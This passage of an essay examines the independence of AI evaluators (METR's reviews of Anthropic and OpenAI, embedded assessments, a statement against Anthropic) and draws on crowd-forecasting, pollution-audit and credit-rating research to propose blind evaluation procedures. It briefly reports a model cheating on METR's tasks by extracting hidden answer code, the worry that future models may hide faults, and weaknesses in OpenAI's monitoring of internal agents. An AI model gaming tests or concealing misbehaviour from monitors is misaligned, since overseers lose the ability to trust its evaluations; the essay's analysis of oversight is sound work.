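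Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index combining many test scores, which in METR's main analysis had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

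Readers can't check much of METR's work on Anthropic. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions about risk and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

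Anthropic's reason is plausible, and many people who worry about AI would not want Anthropic's rivals to speed up either. But the redactions left the public much like buyers in the cascade models, who see what earlier people concluded but not their evidence.

METR also disclosed that one evaluator had been discussing a job with Anthropic. The evaluator declined the company's offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the evaluator's work. Bak-Coleman criticises the job talks without mentioning that the evaluator turned the offer down. He is right, however, that METR could answer "no" to a standard disclosure question about conflicts, because the question covered only whether evaluators worked for the company at the time.

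The likely direction of any evaluator bias is unclear, because a twofold speed-up is worrying for safety but could appeal to someone deciding whether to buy Anthropic's shares. Future access is a clearer source of pressure, and METR itself noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies give it access again.

### Conclusions lose their limits

METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that an overall speed-up above two seemed "plausible". Using figures in the private report,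 METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The public sentence was compatible with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was, which outsiders would not have known without METR.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in mid-July was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's defenders and critics could each quote the conclusion that supports their view.

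The press emphasized the alarming part. The summary of a story by AP (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but did not mention well-specified tasks or the range of 1.3 to 3. Such omissions can turn a narrow finding into a broad one, as happened when people described METR's early work as an audit, but this time the simplified version made the company look more dangerous.

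NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the assessment raised concerns about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and that some people are calling for new regulation. In perhaps the most prominent recent case, the news coverage did not treat METR's presence at a developer as approval, though investors may have.

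### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on their announcements and on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits on the work |
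|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Six people for four months; can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour | The first phase covers only this run |
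| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; no publication of results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Apollo Research also calls its work a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

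Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Assessors who can't talk casually with employees may not learn what to ask about.

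OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this sort of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for doing this voluntarily but has not kept Altman's promise, and both points seem right. Ahmad's description isn't false, since the assessors will see material that outsiders normally don't, but a reader who remembered only Altman's promise would expect much more.

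Goodfire's independence is the hardest to judge. Mowshowitz says its role looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a news report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. According to Bak-Coleman, OpenAI's rival Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. It is unclear whether Anthropic still holds the stake.

OpenAI announced the programme before the new assessments had produced any findings. Anyone who thought better of its models because four respected groups had agreed to examine them was treating the start of a test as a good result. It would be reasonable to think slightly better of the company, since a company with a lot to hide might not have invited the groups.

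Some of the terms should help readers judge the eventual reports. Transluce can say which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

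### A statement against Anthropic

Prestige can also help spread a claim that a company is unsafe. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's share sale, a group of well-known people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They said Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public.

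The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the statement. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the Center's three charges against Anthropic: that it presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The early signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and three winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics. By 24 November there were more than 1,000 signatures, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

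There is no way to tell how many signatories had independent knowledge of Anthropic's safety work. None of the roughly 90 initial signatories gave Anthropic as their affiliation. About a dozen were mathematicians or statisticians, and others included novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal. Some, such as the AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell, work on closely related problems. Others had an interest in the outcome. Igor Babuschkin, for example, runs another AI company, and several campaign groups supplied two or three names each.

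People can assess these charges without inside knowledge, however. Anyone can compare Anthropic's old safety policy with the new one or read its warnings about self-improving AI, and a law professor may be well placed to judge its lobbying. But if most signatories relied on the same few public facts, a thousand signatures add little evidence beyond those facts, just as copied endorsements add little to the first. The charges could also all be true without showing that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors or that any particular model is dangerous.

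The group included people who want to halt AI development and people who want to speed it up. Their agreement carries some weight because a shared ideology doesn't explain it, a point made by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center. But people with opposite views of AI can each have their own reason to dislike a company.

The Center for AI Safety's press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says that the Center "joined" a coalition in signing the statement, while the Center's newsletter says that it led the effort. A reader who saw only the press release might have thought that the coalition had formed independently and that the Center had then agreed with it.

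Casper, who led the Belfer Center study, also signed, so he is not neutral about one of the largest developers. That is a reason to check how his team classified the findings, as one would check the work of an evaluator who had been offered a job by a developer, but it doesn't make the results wrong.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the statement publicly. In September, after a researcher resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives", the company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". It also cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. These are Anthropic's own claims about itself, and they don't address the charge that it has weakened that policy.

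Anthropic's staff know more about its safety work than almost anyone who signed. Fortune (2026) reports that two current employees publicly supported some of the departing researcher's claims. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. His statement is probably better evidence about Anthropic than many of the thousand signatures, and it shows that at least some insiders voice their doubts publicly. Other employees may find it harder to speak out than a senior researcher does.

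The share sale raised more than $81 billion anyway. This is weak evidence about whether investors believed the signatories, because someone can think a company is dangerous and still expect to make money from it.

### Bad news that evaluators brought out

Outside evaluators have published a good deal that was presumably unwelcome to developers, even though developers control access and could easily use that control to make outside evaluation useless. For example, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and said that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought was weak evidence because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed.

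METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Its November estimate of a twofold improvement without full automation suggests that this was a good objection.

The criticism may have had some effect. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) takes account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the report, but still criticises the survey and the missing discussion of partial automation.

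METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced findings unfavorable to OpenAI, even though the company had to approve it. METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

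METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores from OpenAI. It found the bad behaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect and report overt cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour, it would probably detect more serious problems too. METR added that a future model with fewer visible faults might be more worrying, since it could have learned to hide them. A summary that mentioned only METR's reassurance or only the model's record for cheating would leave out part of this argument.

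METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. So even when a company publicly responds to a finding, outsiders may have only its word that the problem is fixed.

Evaluators' disclosures about redactions also seem informative, because they differ from case to case. METR said that, apart from exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers. That November, it said nearly the opposite about Anthropic. A reader who knows this can give the second report's conclusions less weight, or at least know what to ask for.

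These examples are a biased sample, since any report that a developer managed to block would be missing. But they show that evaluators who depend on developers can still criticize them.

### Has anyone overruled their own evidence?

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which someone had private evidence that a leading AI model was unsafe and set it aside because of an endorsement. The closest case from outside this field is the anonymous Delve client's account of security audits.

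The developers in the Belfer Center study were told about serious problems and often made no public response. This comes closer than most cases to showing an endorsement outweighing evidence, but nothing suggests that an endorser's name persuaded them that the problems weren't real, and developers have obvious commercial reasons to say little. METR's assessment and the statement against Anthropic were both public, so the company's investors could read them, but nobody knows what the investors thought about safety.

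Withheld evidence is much better documented. METR had seen the material that Anthropic redacted, and it could tell readers that something was missing but not what it was. A contract keeps an evaluator in this position from disclosing what it saw, and everyone else never sees the evidence.

There is no documented case of people overruling their own tests of AI models, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A business that tries a model, gets bad results and buys it anyway has no reason to publish how it decided. Its internal records might show whether a famous evaluator's name changed the decision, but only if staff wrote down what they thought of the test before they saw the evaluation.

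## Tests of designs that keep judgments independent

Employees who write down what they think of a test before reading a famous evaluator's report leave a useful record and may help their organisation reach a better decision. Researchers have tested this idea on earnings forecasts, estimation puzzles and quiz questions, and the lessons for AI have to come from those studies.

### Blind forecasts at Estimize

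Estimize is a website where anyone can forecast a company's quarterly earnings per share. About a third of its users are financial professionals, and many of the rest are students or people who work in technology. The site averages their forecasts into a consensus. Until late 2015, users could see the consensus and everyone's individual forecasts before entering their own.

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, used the site's logs to identify which users had looked at other users' forecasts before making their own. Their main sample has 38,115 forecasts by 2,516 users, covering 2,147 quarterly results from 730 companies. Users who looked first made forecasts that were about 0.7 cents a share more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate as more users looked. Da and Huang estimate that its error would be 3.8 cents larger if everyone had looked than if nobody had,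 a large difference given that the median error was 3 cents. That estimate is an extrapolation, because hardly any results had more than three quarters of users looking. When Da and Huang split the forecasts for each result by whether the user had looked, the consensus of those who hadn't was more accurate 59% of the time.

Individuals' forecasts can improve while the group's gets worse. Suppose a company will earn 100 cents a share, and three people's private information suggests 88, 104 and 112. If they can see earlier forecasts, the second and third people each move halfway towards the consensus so far.

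| | Forecasts | Average individual error | Error of the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person forecasts alone | 88, 104, 112 | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| Each person sees earlier forecasts | 88, 96, 102 | 6.0 | 4.7 |

Looking helps the third person a great deal. But the first person's low guess now affects all three forecasts and makes up 62.5% of the consensus instead of a third, so the high and low errors no longer cancel out. In general, the squared error of a consensus equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance, a measure of how spread out they are. Looking at other people's forecasts reduces both quantities, and the consensus gets worse if the variance falls by more.

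Users with little information of their own may be the most likely to look at others' forecasts, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. For randomly chosen stocks, the site hid the consensus and all individual forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had entered their own. These users could still see the average forecast of Wall Street analysts. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by a user who could see everything.

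Users who could see other forecasts made individual forecasts that were more accurate by about 0.2 cents and 11% less spread out. However, the consensus of users who could not see other forecasts was more accurate for 62 of 103 results. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001, but this looks like a mistake because a simple sign test gives about 0.02. The effect is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

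In a pilot covering 13 of these results, Da and Huang also compared the blind forecasts with the same users' forecasts after they had seen everyone else's and had a chance to revise. The blind consensus was more accurate for ten results, less accurate for two and tied for one. Most of the differences were tiny. For Apple, the error was 7.44 cents before revision and 7.45 after. The average error was practically the same before and after revision, because the two results where the blind consensus was worse offset the ten where it was better.

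Estimize's blog called the blind data "unequivocally better", according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Research on the wisdom of crowds*. Since November 2015 the site has hidden other people's forecasts from users until they enter their own. Its consensus beat Wall Street's 56.7% of the time before the experiment and 64.1% of the time in the year after the switch. The gain was about nine percentage points for results with ten or fewer forecasts, but only four for those with more than 30, where it could be due to chance. This comparison has no control group, so something else may have improved the forecasts. If the pattern is real, it matters for AI because few AI systems have more than ten evaluators.

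Da and Huang also studied influential users, whom they identified mainly by how often other users viewed their forecasts. When many influential users had already made forecasts, people who looked at others' forecasts gave even less weight to their own information. Most of the paper's evidence indicates that influential users were no more accurate than others, although Da and Huang write in one sentence that they were. Influential users spread good information as well as bad. The final consensus tended to get worse when they raised their forecasts while the company's share price was falling, which suggested they were wrong, and to improve when they lowered their forecasts while the price was falling. Both effects were small.

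### When it helps to see other people's answers

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that a group's estimates can improve when its members see one another's answers. They asked 1,360 people online to estimate things like the calories in a meal or the number of sweets in a jar. Everyone first answered alone. A control group of 320 people then revised their answers twice without new information. The other 1,040 were in networks of 40 people, and before each revision they saw the average answer of the people they were connected to. In half of the networks, everyone had four connections, and in the other half, one randomly chosen person was connected to everyone else, who had no other connections.

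In the equal networks, the error of the group's average fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, while the control groups' average barely changed. People with poor first answers tended to revise them more than people with good ones, which pulled the average towards those who knew more.

In the networks with a central person, the group followed that person. The group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 standard deviations when the central person's answer pulled the average towards the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it pulled the average away. These effects roughly cancelled out across all questions.

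A famous evaluator of AI systems is in much the same position as the central person, except that the evaluator wasn't chosen at random. The theory paper *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks* (2022) proves that social influence improves a group's estimate if the more accurate members have more influence, and worsens it if they have less. So it matters whether more famous evaluators are also more accurate on the question at hand. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on one question barely predicted accuracy on the next. An evaluator with weeks of access to a model may well be more accurate than others about that model, but not necessarily about the next one.

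A dominant person can also help when a few people's guesses are wildly wrong. If most people guess that a jar holds a few hundred sweets and one person guesses 50,000, the average is far too high, and almost any single member would do better. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that groups with more concentrated influence did better when the first guesses included extreme values, and worse when they did not. Using the median instead of the average would also limit the damage from wild guesses, without giving anyone extra influence.

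Becker's 2018 thesis, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, which includes the network experiment, concludes that organisations may do better to manage how people communicate than to keep them apart. This conflicts with Da and Huang less than it seems to, because everyone in the network experiment answered alone before seeing anyone else's answer. The users in the Estimize pilot did too, and revising their forecasts made little difference on average. The harm at Estimize came mostly from people who saw the consensus before committing to a number.

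Frey and van de Rijt's *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* tested what happens without that private first answer. According to EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 questions with two possible answers each, such as which of two shapes was larger. In one condition, people answered in turn and saw how many earlier people had chosen each answer, while in the other they saw no one else's answers. On the 25 questions that most people could answer correctly alone, the majority was right in 179 of 200 cases when people answered independently and in 160 when they saw earlier answers. Independent groups did better in seven of the eight sessions and tied in the other. As at Estimize, however, seeing earlier answers made individuals more accurate.

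In a larger online experiment, groups of 100 eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but not on hard ones. Seeing earlier answers still helped large groups with questions that most people got wrong alone. The majority was right on 30% of these questions, compared with 9% when people answered independently. Keeping judgments independent therefore does little to correct an error that nearly everyone shares. If most evaluators misunderstand a new kind of risk, keeping them apart will produce several reports with the same mistake.

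Discussion is also riskier when a group has to vote yes or no. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, show that discussion can make a group's average estimate more accurate while making its vote less accurate. Suppose a program is acceptable if it makes at most 10 dangerous errors per 1,000 uses, and the true rate is 12. Five evaluators first estimate 2, 6, 8, 11 and 13, so three would call it acceptable. After discussion, their estimates are 7, 8, 9, 9 and 12. The average has risen from 8 to 9, closer to the truth, but four evaluators would now call the program acceptable. Anyone who saw only the votes would think the case for the program had grown stronger. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith recommend keeping people independent if they must vote, and letting them learn from one another if the group can use their estimates instead.

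### A first group that decides alone

Estimize users who could not see other people's forecasts made worse forecasts than they would have otherwise, and the benefit of their independence went to whoever used the consensus.

In *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, Sgroi (2002) proposes that a planner require only a first group, called guinea pigs, to decide early without seeing what others have done. Everyone else then sees all the group's decisions at once.

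In the binary cascade model, buyers whose tests are right 70% of the time settle on the right answer 84.5% of the time if they decide in turn and follow their own test when undecided. This rises to about 90% if the first five decide alone, and to 95% if the first eleven do. Those eleven make about 3.3 mistakes in total, compared with 2.2 if they could see one another's choices, but later buyers avoid enough mistakes to make up the difference after about a dozen purchases. For a product that thousands of hospitals might buy, the benefit far outweighs the early mistakes, provided that every member of the first group runs a test.

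People may need a reason to judge independently. Sgroi's planner can force people to decide early, and a company can recruit early users through promotions. Sgroi notes that promotion can help a firm overcome herding, but a firm may want this whether its product is valuable or worthless, so a company's own choice of early users deserves some suspicion. Estimize rewarded users with points and prizes for beating Wall Street's forecast and gave disproportionately more points for bold forecasts that turned out to be right, which gave users a reason to act on information that nobody else had.

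Evidence conflicts on which rewards keep people's judgments independent. *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) reports that people converged on the group's average when paid for their own accuracy, but kept more diverse opinions when paid for the group's accuracy. In Frey and van de Rijt's online experiment, however, people paid only for their own accuracy followed earlier answers less than people with a mixed reward did. Hiding other people's answers is probably safer than relying on payment to make people ignore them.

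### A procedure for AI evaluators

Suppose several hospitals want to know whether a program that predicts which patients will deteriorate is safe to use. They appoint a coordinator, who recruits a first group of five evaluators.

| Step | Support for it |
|---|---|
| The coordinator announces who the five evaluators are before they start | Extrapolation. Readers would notice if a report never appeared |
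| Each evaluator files a test plan with the coordinator, including what would count as failure | Extrapolation. This makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the results |
| The coordinator removes the names of investors, partners and customers from the materials | Peer review trials, in which hiding authors' names reduced bias a little |
| The evaluators work without seeing one another's results | Experiments on forecasts and quiz questions by Da and Huang and by Frey and van de Rijt |
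| Each evaluator reports a number, such as the share of deteriorating patients missed, as well as a verdict | Theory and experiments on how estimates and votes can diverge |
| All five publish on the same day | Extrapolation from the theory of a first group and from blind forecasting |
| The evaluators then compare results and publish any revisions beside the originals | The network experiment and the Estimize pilot |

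Suppose four evaluators find that the program misses between 8% and 12% of deteriorating patients, and the fifth finds that it misses 24%. If a famous university had already published the 8% figure, the fifth evaluator might have assumed that its own test was faulty and looked for cases to exclude. If all five publish simultaneously, the 24% figure comes out and everyone can ask whether the fifth evaluator made a mistake or, for example, was the only one to test the program at a small rural hospital. The evaluators could settle this in the last step, and readers could check whether anyone changed a figure without a good reason.

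Same-day publication should also reduce reputational herding, because an evaluator can't follow a majority whose opinion it doesn't know. But it might still guess what the others will say and soften a surprising result to be safe. Filing the test plan in advance limits this only partly, since interpreting the results still takes judgment.

Blind work stops evaluators from copying one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. If all five evaluators use patient records from the same large hospital, they could all miss the same problem. The coordinator should read the test plans before work begins and ask for changes if they rely on the same data or methods, which can be done without telling any evaluator what the others plan.

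Hiding the backers will often be impossible, because anyone who tests a leading AI company's newest model will probably recognise it and know who has invested in the company. Hiding the system's name from the people who score its answers is more realistic.

A developer whose contracts require approval before publication, as OpenAI's do, could also disrupt the timetable by approving four favourable reports on time and delaying the fifth. Before testing starts, the coordinator would need the developer to agree to the publication date and to limits on what it can remove from the reports. An evaluator that finds an urgent danger should still tell the developer and the coordinator immediately rather than wait for that date. The coordinator should then warn hospitals already using the program, even if the other evaluators hear about it and can no longer work blind.

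## Tests of designs that change who pays endorsers and what they disclose

Five evaluators who work blind and publish on the same day can still mislead hospitals if the vendor chose all five and each hopes to be hired again next year. Evolv, for example, paid for the test that gave its scanner such a high score. Careful judgment also doesn't help when bad results stay private, as Tesla's crash data did until a statistician sued for it. The best evidence on changing these conditions comes from outside AI, in an experiment with factories in western India. Economists have also studied who pays for credit ratings and who exposes corporate fraud.

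### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, in which some plants neither chose nor paid their auditors.

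The old system had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, and plants paid an average of 24,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

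All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. Duflo and colleagues left 240 under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233. They assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

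Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules. Nobody used the results to reward or punish auditors, so the repeat readings show how accurate the reports were when auditors expected no check.

| Readings within the legal limit | Plants under the old rules | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
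| Difference (false passes) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Under the old rules, 73% of auditors' readings for particulate air pollution were just below the limit (75–100% of it), compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. They still did some of this under the new rules, when 39% of their readings and 14% of the repeat readings were in that range.

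Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported readings as within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old rules. The reform therefore can't have worked only by attracting more honest auditors.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how strong an auditor's approval was as evidence. If auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one, then under the old rules they passed every reading that was truly within the limit and about 65% of those over it, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. The lenient, paid endorser in the earlier worked example had a ratio of 1.6, and one bad result from an observer's own test outweighed its endorsement. Under the new rules, auditors passed only about 14% of the readings over the limit, which raised the ratio to about 7. That may be too high, because honest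 mistakes in opposite directions could partly cancel out, but the improvement is large.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This result is less certain than the one about reporting, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, and capping a few extreme readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

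The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, probably because they were the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities less than 10% of the time when its own inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when the reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where somebody was likely to act on them. Evaluators of AI models have much less backing of this kind, since the Belfer Center study found no specific public response from companies to 86% of serious findings.

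Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a single package, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but they didn't randomise that change separately. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. A reform that copied only one part might therefore achieve very little.

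The full set of Gujarat audit reforms would be hard to copy for AI. A second team could rerun a test of how many deteriorating patients a program misses, much as the colleges repeated chimney readings. But a judgment such as METR's, that a model poses a low risk of catastrophe, isn't a measurement that can be repeated. Random assignment also requires several capable evaluators, and few organisations can test the most advanced models. Even in Gujarat, about 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, although the state could legally close them for it. An AI developer that takes part voluntarily can drop out more easily.

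The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300.

### Who pays for credit ratings

In the early 1970s, the main American credit rating agencies stopped charging investors for ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. While S&P still charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason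 to please the issuer, because it expected higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality.

This is good evidence that the source of payment affects ratings, but higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, the comparison of the two agencies had no repeat measurements to show which rating was right. A company may share more private information with an agency it has hired. Other research on the same change found that, once agencies charged issuers, their more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits and the agencies became relatively better at predicting default. AI developers might likewise share more information with an evaluator they had chosen.

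Duflo and colleagues cite two further studies that point towards bias. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its more commercially minded ratings team, and that the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently had better information than its ratings reflected.

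More competition among reviewers may not help if the companies under review still choose the reviewer, because a company with more reviewers to choose from can more easily find a generous one. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that Moody's and S&P's ratings went up when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. Their ratings also became worse at predicting default and corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded.

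But the evidence on competition is disputed. Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising for other reasons. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) accounted for differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of governments' credit ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

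A competitor with different customers may have a better effect. Xia studied Egan-Jones, a small agency that investors pay, in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (2014). After Egan-Jones began to rate a company, S&P's ratings of it followed the company's credit risk more closely, and changes in those ratings gave investors more information. Xia argues that S&P worried more about its reputation once investors could compare its ratings with another agency's. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have chosen those attracting more attention, which could have made S&P more careful anyway.

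Investors who pay for credit ratings also have an interest in the result. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which the paying client's position biased participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the company being rated had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a distorted rating. Hospitals that paid for tests of a program they had already bought might also prefer a good result.

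Having users pay also conflicts with making results public. A common explanation for why the rating agencies stopped charging investors is that photocopiers let people share ratings without paying. If a group of hospitals paid for a test and published the results, every other hospital could use them for free, so each might wait for somebody else to pay. Public money or a compulsory levy on vendors could avoid this problem, as long as vendors couldn't choose who did the test.

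### Rewards for people who know of a problem

Changing who pays an evaluator does not help employees who already know about a fault. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, auditors for 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, for 7%. In 82% of the cases where an employee who exposed a fraud was publicly named, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their responsibilities changed.

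Rewards seem to lead more employees to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. These rewards are most often available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

Dyck and colleagues did not assign rewards at random, and health care differs from other industries in many ways. For example, its frauds may be easier for an ordinary employee to recognise. The study can't count frauds that nobody discovered. Still, the gap is large and in the expected direction. It also fits the account of the anonymous Delve client, whose company kept quiet because telling the truth might have lost it sales.

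A reward for exposing fraud would rarely help the nurse who saw the program miss three patients, because three misses don't show that anyone lied. It would be more useful to someone at the vendor who had seen the product fail a test and then read an advertisement calling it safe. If nobody had tested the product, there would be no test result to expose.

### Proposals for AI

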